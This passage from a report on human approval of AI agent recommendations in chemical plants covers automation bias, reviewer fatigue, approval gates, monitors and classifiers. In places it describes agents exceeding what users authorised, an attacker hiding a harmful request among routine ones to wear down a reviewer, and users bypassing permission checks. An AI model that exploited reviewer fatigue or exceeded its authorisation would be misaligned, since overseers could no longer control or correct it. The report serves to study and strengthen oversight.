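The last screen combined the relevant earlier steps and the pending action in one statement, for example that the attachment contained data from raw invoice rows. It linked this statement to the events it was based on but didn't show whether the request broke the rules.

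Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the missing facts, but this more than doubled their decision time. The benefit of reorganising those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for bad requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganised facts than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests on each screen.

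These percentages may not apply to plant engineers, who know their equipment and probably see far fewer bad requests. But even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the violations, which is a good reason to have software check for them too.

Hossain and colleagues tested such software separately. Their monitor records which data went into each file and blocks a request if it violates the instructions or if the records are too incomplete to tell. They ran two small language models, each on 120 tasks that contained an attack. The monitor reduced runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also stopped some legitimate work, so completed tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120 for the first model and from 110 to 106 for the second.

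The monitor depended heavily on its record of earlier steps. In a separate test, it detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 without that record. With incomplete event data, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished, because the monitor blocked requests it could not assess. A plant that often records pump switches late could have similar interruptions.

The alarm limit needs a much simpler record. For each request, the software can compare the proposed limit with the one approved in the last full MOC review, rather than the current limit. The agent's second request then counts as a 2 °C change, which exceeds the process engineer's authority, so it goes to MOC.

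## Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Tying an approval to one exact action means the plant does what the operator agreed to, even if that was a mistake. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers sometimes agreed to mistakes even with all the relevant facts on the screen. Fatigue from repeated prompts can make reviewers careless, but people also accept wrong advice when they have only one recommendation to judge, enough time, and correct evidence a click away.

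### Errors of commission and omission

A reviewer who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, such as raising the invented reactor's alarm limit because the agent recommended it. A reviewer who misses a problem that the system did not flag makes an error of omission, such as failing to start the standby pump because none of the three recommendations mentioned it. An approval gate can catch wrong advice but not missing advice, because missing advice produces no request to approve.

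Psychologists attribute these errors to automation bias and to complacency, which means not monitoring or checking an automated system enough. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

A reviewer who approves a wrongly advised feed cut without checking any trends is complacent. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguish this error from that of a reviewer who checks the trends, sees that they contradict the aid, and believes the aid anyway. The two are hard to separate in practice.

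Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias by where people direct their attention. In the experiments they reviewed, complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. An operator reviewing a feed cut may also be answering the radio, signing permits and watching another unit. Someone soon notices if she neglects any of these, but neglecting the check on the agent usually has no consequence because the agent is usually right.

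Manzey and colleagues describe how this pattern can reinforce itself. Correct advice builds trust, and a person who trusts the aid checks it less. Because less checking rarely has bad consequences, the person then checks even less, without necessarily deciding to.

### How an operator approves the wrong feed cut

Suppose recommendation (a), the 8% feed cut, is wrong this time. Cooling water flow has fallen to 70% of normal, but the flow meter has drifted and reads 95%, so the agent concludes that a small cut will be enough for now. If the operator knew the real flow, she would start the standby pump at once.

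People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have made their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this anchoring. Suppose an agent reports that a bearing is wearing and cooling flow is at 95%, and recommends cutting the feed by 8%. A reviewer who reads this before forming her own view starts by asking whether the cut is acceptable, when it would be more useful to ask what is wrong with the cooling.

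She then checks the evidence, as a careful reviewer should, by opening the two trends cited in the action record, vibration and cooling-water flow. The vibration is rising and the flow is at 95%, as the agent described. She doesn't open the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor, because it isn't in the record.

The water's outlet temperature would have exposed the error. The heat the water carries away is proportional to its flow times its temperature rise. Suppose the water normally warms by 10 °C. If the reactor gives off the same heat, the water should warm by 10 / 0.95, or about 10.5 °C, at 95% of normal flow, and by about 14.3 °C at 70%. The outlet is therefore nearly 4 °C hotter than it would be if the flow reading were correct.

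Checking the flow trend gave the operator no new evidence, because the agent had used the same meter. Suppose she initially thought there was a 10% chance that the flow figure was wrong. The trend shows 95% whether the meter is right or wrong, so her estimate should still be 10%, although she probably feels more confident in the figure.

The outlet temperature is separate evidence. Suppose it looks normal 95% of the time when the flow reading is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. A normal temperature would then reduce the chance that the flow reading is wrong from 10% to (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.6%. A high temperature would raise it to about 68%.

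The simulation also started from a flow of 95%, so its predicted peak of 100 °C is too low. The operator sees that the agent, the trend and the simulation agree, but all three depend on one meter. She approves the cut, which is too small (an error of commission), and the standby pump stays off (an error of omission). The log records a review of several minutes in which she opened every trend the agent cited.

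### A flight simulation with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the results in more detail. The participants, 80 undergraduates, used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

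The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no instruction on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Some of its figures are calculated from the published averages by subtraction.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
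| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, people with the aid did better than people without it. The published abstract reports the opposite, which is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. On average, people with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. The aid would have done more harm than good if errors on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as errors on the others. In a plant, the ratio could easily be higher.

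Nine of the 39 aided participants whose results Skitka analysed followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. On average, the 39 estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this. People who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

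In a further experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs, the pairs did no better than the individuals. Participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The second person in each pair had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the screen, which may be a fair imitation of a busy control room. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no difference either.

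### AutoCAMS and the people who checked everything

AutoCAMS, a simulation closer to plant work, represents the life-support system of a space capsule, with valves, tanks, flow meters and sensors under automatic control. When a fault occurs, the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, and until it is finished the operator must control the affected system by hand.

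Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults and order repairs, then tested them on what they had learned. Fourteen then worked without help, and the other 42 used one of three versions of an aid that diagnosed each fault. One version gave only the diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated version carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

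The aid made 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not too difficult to diagnose.

Skipped checks can explain only some of the 18 students' mistakes. Seven students had skipped some of the necessary readings, but mouse-click records showed that the other 11 had opened all of them, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because they had noticed that something was wrong. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

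To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. The results suggested three ways in which a check can fail. In the reactor, each could lead the operator to approve the feed cut:

| How the check fails | What the operator does | What the log shows |
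|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Never opens the outlet temperature | Trend not opened |
| Evidence discounted | Sees the high temperature and blames the thermometer | Trend opened |
| Looking without seeing | Opens the trend but doesn't take in the value | Trend opened |

A supervisor who audits reviews by checking which screens people opened would catch incomplete checks but miss cases where a reviewer looked at the relevant information without noticing the problem. Longer deadlines might not help much in those cases, since a reviewer who has noticed nothing wrong has no reason to use the extra time.

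The second experiment also varied how many correct diagnoses the aid gave before the final wrong one. Some students received five and others 20, and half of each group also saw the aid fail at the very beginning. Failures affected the students more strongly than correct diagnoses did.

Seeing an aid fail during training can make people more careful, but perhaps only about the kind of failure they saw. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier AutoCAMS studies in which 21% (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Across these studies, participants who had never experienced a failure of the aid were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

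In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 participants to use a diagnostic aid. During training, some saw the aid miss a fault, and the others only heard that it could fail. Those who had seen a miss later watched more carefully for faults the aid didn't announce and missed fewer of them, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. An operator who has seen an agent miss a pump trip may therefore watch the alarms closely and still accept a wrong diagnosis from it.

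### Pilots, controllers and users of LLMs

Professionals make these errors too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to respond to ice forming on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when an aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The aid that recommended an action did more harm when it was wrong.

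That result favours plant agents that explain over ones that recommend, but the evidence is mixed. In the AutoCAMS experiment, 6 of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 7 of 14 when it also listed actions, and 5 of 14 when it offered to carry them out. With groups this small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same trade-off in an air traffic control task. Compared with working unaided, people detecting conflicts between aircraft were more accurate when the aid was correct and made more errors when it was wrong.

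These aids produced short messages, whereas an LLM agent produces an explanation, which gives the reviewer more to check but also more reasons to believe it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. An action record that lists historian tags and times could have the same effect on an operator. She can use the tags to check the figures, but they also make the recommendation look as if it has already been checked.

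Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong advice. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced software developers supervising coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts were especially prone to rely on AI for work just outside their own field, such as programming in an unfamiliar language. A process engineer judging a diagnosis based on a vibration spectrum is in much the same position.

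*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programming, where people can usually run the code again after a mistake. Its findings show which shortcuts plant reviewers might take, but not how often they would take them.

### Loss of skill and process awareness

Reviewers also need the knowledge to recognise an error, and using an agent may erode it. Mitchell and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) as arguing that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they will need when it fails. For the feed cut, the reviewer needs to know that the outlet temperature can expose a false flow reading. An operator who has diagnosed cooling faults herself probably knows this, but one who has spent five years approving an agent's diagnoses may not think of it.

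The AutoCAMS experiment provides limited evidence of skill loss. When the aid was removed after two hours, the students diagnosed faults no worse than before and did so faster, probably because of practice. Students who had carried out the actions themselves while using the aid became better at manually keeping the oxygen level within its range, while those whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse.

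Manzey and colleagues call these signs weak. If the difference is real, it is a reason to have operators enter approved setpoints themselves. But entering setpoints does not give them practice in diagnosis, and a two-hour experiment cannot show how their diagnostic skill changes over several years.

New staff may be more at risk than experienced ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may not develop the knowledge they need to step in when it fails. If a plant introduces an agent while its control room is full of experienced operators, they could review its advice well for some years, but the quality of review could decline as they retire.

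Process awareness, or knowing what the plant is doing now, can disappear much faster than skill. Before the agent was installed, the operator checked the main trends every hour to find problems early. If she now waits for recommendations, she may still know how to diagnose a cooling fault but not know that the cooling valve has been opening wider since early morning. When a recommendation arrives, she has to work out what happened over the last few hours, and the quickest way is to read the agent's summary, which she is supposed to be checking.

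### When following is sensible and rejection is the error

Following a reliable system is often the right choice. Suppose the agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right, and the operator rejects 3 of the 5 wrong ones and 4 of the 95 right ones. She would have made 5 errors by approving everything. With her review she made 6, approving 2 wrong recommendations and rejecting 4 right ones, so her review made things worse if only the number of errors matters.

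The result changes if approving a wrong recommendation causes ten times the loss of rejecting a right one. Approving everything then loses 50 units, and her review reduces that to 24. A plant therefore cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether its reviewers rely on the agent too much. An operator who approves everything may be responding sensibly to the agent's record, but she catches none of its remaining errors, which are the reason the plant installed the approval gate.

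People do reject good advice, and this can cancel out much of a good aid's benefit. In both experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure made decisions worse, and the aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the screen with which reviewers approved the fewest bad requests also led them to refuse about one good request in seven.

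A single visible failure can also damage trust considerably, according to earlier research that Manzey and colleagues cite. In the invented plant, an operator who sees the agent recommend a higher alarm limit while a cooling pump is failing may reasonably conclude that the agent doesn't understand the reactor. If she then also dismisses its earlier advice to replace the bearing, she rejects probably the soundest of its three recommendations. The operators who regard the repeated temperature alarm as a nuisance may already be making the same mistake.

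### How far the laboratory results apply to plants

The participants in the experiments by Skitka and by Manzey and colleagues were students with a few hours' training or less, and their mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. The evidence from professionals comes mainly from aviation, including a study Skitka mentions in which two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias. None of this evidence involves LLMs or people running a refinery, power station or chemical plant.

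There are good reasons to expect plant operators to do better. They know their equipment, including which meters tend to drift, and they will live with the consequences. For maintenance and MOC decisions they also have days to ask a colleague or test a pump, while the AutoCAMS students worked with an on-screen clock showing how long each fault had lasted.

Other differences make wrong advice harder to catch in a plant. The students saw 18 correct diagnoses before the wrong one, while an operator may see hundreds of good recommendations over several months. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that people sometimes rely too much on automation because it has worked well for a long time before its first failure. The simulations also made errors unusually easy to prove. The gauges in the flight task were always accurate, and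 two to four readings were enough to check most AutoCAMS diagnoses. In a plant, the reading that contradicts the agent may be wrong, so an operator who discounts it will sometimes be right.

The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how many wrong recommendations operators in a particular control room would approve. Even within AutoCAMS, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75% across studies. The direction of the effect is more consistent, since wrong advice made performance worse than no advice both among students in AutoCAMS and among pilots. An operator with twenty years' experience may know that the cooling-water flow meter drifts, but she still has to remember this while reading a recommendation that gives the flow as 95%.

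## How approval volume produces rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without reviewing it closely enough to find an error. Even a conscientious operator can end up doing it when too many requests arrive. Knowing that a flow meter drifts, for example, helps her only if she has time to think about it. If she gets five recommendations in a shift, she can compare each one with other readings or ask someone to check a gauge, but if she gets two hundred, she may read little more than the heading before approving.

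### How many errors pass

Let N be the number of recommendations in a shift, p the share that are wrong, and d the detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects. On average, the number of errors that pass is:

N · p · (1 − d)

Suppose agents across a large site send one reviewer 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and 2% of them, or 4, are wrong. She will approve an average of 0.8 wrong recommendations per shift if she catches 80% of the errors, and 2.8 if she catches 30%.

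The reviewer's detection rate depends partly on how long she can spend on each recommendation. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005), a study of control-room alarms, cites earlier research that advises against loading people for more than 80% of the time available. In a 480-minute shift, that leaves 384 minutes. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do 64. Checking all 200 recommendations would take 1,200 minutes, which is more than three reviewers' work.

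The table compares her options, assuming that a six-minute check catches 80% of errors and a check of under two minutes catches 30%.

| What the reviewer does | Errors passed per shift | Left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 200 for under two minutes each | 2.8 | 0 |
| Checks 64 at random for six minutes each, approves the rest unread | 3.0 | 0 |
| Checks 64 at random for six minutes each, holds the rest | 0.3 | 136 |

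With these figures, if she carefully reviews a random third of the queue and approves the rest unchecked, she does no better than if she skims all of it. Holding the rest lets the fewest errors through, but leaves 272 recommendations waiting after two shifts, many of them out of date. A manager who sees the queue growing will probably ask for faster approvals.

The detection rates in the table are invented, but better review does seem to take more effort. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the group whose screen led them to approve the fewest bad requests reported an average workload of 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the group that saw only a short description. Each volunteer judged only 12 requests, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could keep up that effort for 200 requests.

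### Why the approval rate reveals so little

Plants can easily count approvals, so a manager may be tempted to use the approval rate to judge the quality of review. If the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation, the share she approves is:

1 − p · d

If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and one who never reads them approves 100%. The reviewers who detect 80% and 30% of errors approve 98.4% and 99.4%, respectively. Over a shift of 200 recommendations, that full range is only 196 to 200 approvals. The number of wrong recommendations would typically vary by about two from shift to shift, so a single shift's approval rate is almost no evidence of how well the reviewer detects errors.

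False rejections make the approval rate even less informative. Someone who rejected 2% of recommendations at random would approve 98%, the same as the perfect reviewer, but would let through 98% of the errors. A plant that set a target for rejections would encourage random rejections.

A rising approval rate can mean either that the agent makes fewer errors or that the reviewer catches fewer. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) faced this ambiguity in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

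The code changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think declining scrutiny is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality and cannot rule out that the agents began writing better code, which would also attract fewer comments.

In their data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as the comments became fewer and shorter. The likely reason is that requests waited longer in a queue. A plant therefore shouldn't treat the time between a recommendation and its approval as time someone spent reviewing it.

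### Anthropic's test of coding prompts

Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which requests are wrong. The AI company Anthropic created such a case for Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

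Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If users rejected only bad commands, the 97% could mean that 3% of commands were bad and users caught all of them, or that 30% were bad and users caught a tenth. The 39% figure for plans shows that users do reject some requests, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so it isn't a detection rate either.

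For the test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions on these commands with those of its classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action.

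| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The post gives the totals of 143 and 937 and the counts of 800 and 6, and the other figures follow by subtraction. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, the testers rejected only 6, or about 5%. If a plant screens recommendations with software first, its reviewers see only the errors the software missed. Those errors may also be harder for people to spot, although 6 is a small number to generalise from.

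Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Some of the decline may be due to a change in which testers remained, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The post announces that the classifier will replace most permission prompts by default, and promotes the change as a way to get more work out of the product. The post also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier would have blocked in the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

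Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports less favourable figures from real use. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. The post says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Both posts still recommend careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

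Plant operators would probably catch more than 13.6% of such errors. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, while an operator knows her reactor and may be standing near it. She also receives recommendations more slowly than an agent issues commands. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, while an incorrect feed cut can look just like a correct one. The decline over a session is therefore more relevant to plants than the rate itself.

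People who get too many approval prompts may also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even new users run about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105, with automatic approval a cause in 80 of those. Such reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, but they do show the harm that can follow if heavy prompting leads users to turn it on. In a plant, the equivalent would be a tired shift team asking for a standing approval for all feed changes.

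### Rare errors are harder to find

Even without fatigue, people tend to miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people who searched displays for targets missed 7% of them when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

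Older research on vigilance found that people miss rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. A request in an approval queue also stays until the reviewer acts on it, but she can still miss a rare error even though nothing forces her to hurry.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to attention drifting from the task. If that also happens in approval work, a reviewer could look at a wrong recommendation for two minutes while thinking about something else.

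A better agent could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations in the illustration falls from 2% to 1%, leaving 2 errors per shift. If the reviewer still detects 80% of them, 0.4 per shift get through on average, down from 0.8 before the agent improved. But if her detection rate drops below 60%, more errors get through than before. At 50%, for example, the average is 1.0 per shift.

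This reversal is possible but far from certain. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, when targets were rare, people missed a larger share of them but fewer in total, 0.3 per hundred displays compared with 3.5 when targets were common. A better agent may still make the plant safer, even if the reviewer contributes less than her detection rate in an early trial suggested.

The effect is also hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Detection of rare targets increased only when they inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback on the answers, which also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

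Participants in these experiments searched for objects, while a reviewer has to reason about whether an action makes sense. Still, a plant shouldn't assume that a forced delay before the approve button activates will restore a reviewer's attention.

### The alarms already use some of the capacity

A control-room operator also has to answer alarms, so she doesn't have 384 minutes free for recommendations. Process plants have studied alarm load for decades, and the industry association EEMUA published target alarm rates in its Publication 191 in 1999. The table shows these targets as Reising and Montgomery report them, with equivalents for an eight-hour shift. Their study team added the category for 2 to 5 alarms, which EEMUA had left undefined.

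| Average alarms per 10 minutes | Category | Alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely to be acceptable | Under 48 |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | 48 to 96 |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | 96 to 240 |
| 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding | 240 to 480 |
| Over 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable | Over 480 |

EEMUA has since revised the guide, most recently in *Alarm Systems* (2024). Citing EEMUA 191 and the alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* gives a similar limit. Over the long term, an operator can manage at most 12 new alarms an hour, or 2 every ten minutes.

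The 200 recommendations in the illustration average 4.2 every ten minutes. If each needed only as much attention as an alarm, that rate would count as "possibly over-demanding" even with no alarms, and a six-minute review needs far more attention than most alarms.

Reising and Montgomery found an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, or about 110 per shift, across 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. They cite an estimate of about 49 seconds per alarm, based on videos of operators handling upsets in a training simulator. At that rate, 110 alarms take 90 minutes, which leaves time for 49 six-minute reviews instead of 64. This figure is rough because alarms in normal operation may take less time. The data are also more than twenty years old, and the companies acknowledged that the sample overrepresented their better consoles.

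The conflict is greatest when something goes wrong. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a rate higher than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Of the 37 consoles, 24 had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. At 49 seconds each, 100 alarms would take an operator 82 minutes. An agent that reads the same alarms will probably send more recommendations during a flood, when the operator has no time to check them.

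### Models of when to ask for approval

If attention is limited, asking for it too often might reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer of coding-agent actions whose reliability falls as the reviews add up. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Software gives each action a risk score, sends the riskier ones to a reviewer and lets the others run. C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

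Turan varied how many of 125 actions the software sent for review. With a review capacity of 25, sending 64% of the actions gave the best result, letting through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending all of them let through 57%. Safety rises and then falls as the share of actions reviewed increases.

This is a modelling result, and Turan states that the curve follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires. Nobody measured human reviewers, and the 125 actions include many hard cases by design. The model shows how more reviews could reduce safety, but a plant can't use it to work out how many reviews would be too many.

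With a capacity of 25, the same formula gives an average detection rate of about 38% for a reviewer who sees all 200 recommendations, so about 2.5 of the 4 errors pass. If software instead picks 50 recommendations that contain 3 of the errors, the reviewer detects 87% of those 3, and about 1.4 errors pass in total, including the one nobody reviewed. If the software picks 50 at random, they contain only one error on average, and about 3.1 pass. Reducing the number of reviews helps in this model only if the software can identify which recommendations are risky.

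In the model, actions that nobody reviews go ahead, but an advisory-only plant can discard or hold unreviewed recommendations. If it reviewed the well-chosen 50 and discarded or held the other 150, only about 0.4 errors would pass, but it would also lose any good advice among those 150.

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a harmful request among routine ones. When software sent 88% of routine actions for review in Turan's simulation, 50 routine actions were enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. A malfunctioning agent could also tire a reviewer by repeating the same request.

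*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) considers the separate problem of how often an agent should stop for confirmation during one long task. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, all ten steps of a task are right only 35% of the time. A user who checks only at the end may have to find an early mistake and have the agent redo everything after it. Checking every step avoids this but takes time.

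Their model combines the time needed to confirm, find, correct and redo steps with the chance of an error at each one. It works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that give the shortest expected time. In a test with 48 people supervising simulated agents, tasks took 229 seconds on average with these checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late.

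A plant shouldn't adopt such a schedule unchanged, because it minimises the user's time rather than the harm from errors. Redoing a step in an online shopping task takes a few seconds, but operators can't undo the venting of a vessel. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions.

The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the work so far is right. In the paper's preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Such a miss would matter more in practice than in the model, because the model treats everything before a passed check as correct and searches only later steps for the cause of a problem. The schedule also doesn't account for fatigue, so the fiftieth check counts as much as the first.

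### Production pressure and the reviewer's own costs

A reviewer with enough time may still have reasons to approve. Suppose the agent recommends postponing a repair, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. A wrong approval would cost the plant $50,000 and a needless rejection $1,000 (both figures are invented). The expected cost of approving is 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000, and the expected cost of rejecting is 0.9 × $1,000, or $900, so rejecting the recommendation would be better for the plant.

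If the approver rejects the recommendation, she spends half an hour writing down her reasons and explaining them to the planner. If she approves it and it turns out to be wrong, she might face 20 hours of investigation, but only if someone traces the failure to her decision. Suppose the chance of that is one in ten, since several people may have signed and the equipment may not fail for months. If the recommendation also has a one in ten chance of being wrong, approving it takes an expected 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 hours, or 12 minutes, of her time. She therefore has a reason to approve it even though she has judged the risk correctly.

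Approval software can make this imbalance worse if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation. A supervisor can do the same by questioning every rejection that turns out to be unnecessary but never asking about approvals.

Rewarding people for finding errors may help, but perhaps only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. This was a laboratory search task, so it is only indirect evidence about bonuses or praise in a control room.

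Production pressure pushes reviewers towards whatever keeps the plant running today, which sometimes means rejecting a recommendation. In the invented reactor, a manager with a late order would want the operator to reject the 8% feed cut and the planner to keep the bearing replacement on day 21. The same manager might welcome the higher alarm limit, which wouldn't reduce output and would stop the interruptions. Reviewers who gave in on all three would reject the two cautious recommendations and approve the risky one. Their overall approval rate could still look normal, so detecting this pressure would require counting approvals separately for recommendations that protect output and those that reduce it.

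## Designing and testing a review that catches errors

Asking reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to change much. In one of Skitka's flight simulations, showing the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect. A plant has more control over which recommendations reach the reviewer, what she sees first and how easily she can check the recommendations. Most experiments on these choices used online workers or students, so a plant also has to test whether its own reviewers find errors.

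### Sorting recommendations by consequence

A plant can start by asking people to review fewer actions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose an approval gate with three stages. Software first blocks everything on a list of forbidden actions, then passes everything on a list of low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. They sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. They report no experiment on this design.

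In an advisory-only plant, passing a recommendation doesn't mean that software carries it out. It can mean that the recommendation goes to a list that somebody reads once a day. The invented plant might use these tiers:

| Tier | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Change an SIS limit; give a job an emergency code | Software discards it and alerts the agent's engineer |
| Minor and easy to undo | Take an extra vibration reading | Goes to a daily list |
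| Moderate and possible to undo | (a) Cut the feed by 8% | One operator reviews it |
| Serious, or weakens a protection | (b) Take the duty pump out of service; (c) raise the alarm limit | Independent check and second reviewer, within the usual procedure |

As with emergency codes, the agent shouldn't choose the tier, even though its action record has a field for reversibility. The tier also depends on the state of the plant. Operators can normally reverse a feed increase in minutes, but not once the reactor has overheated.

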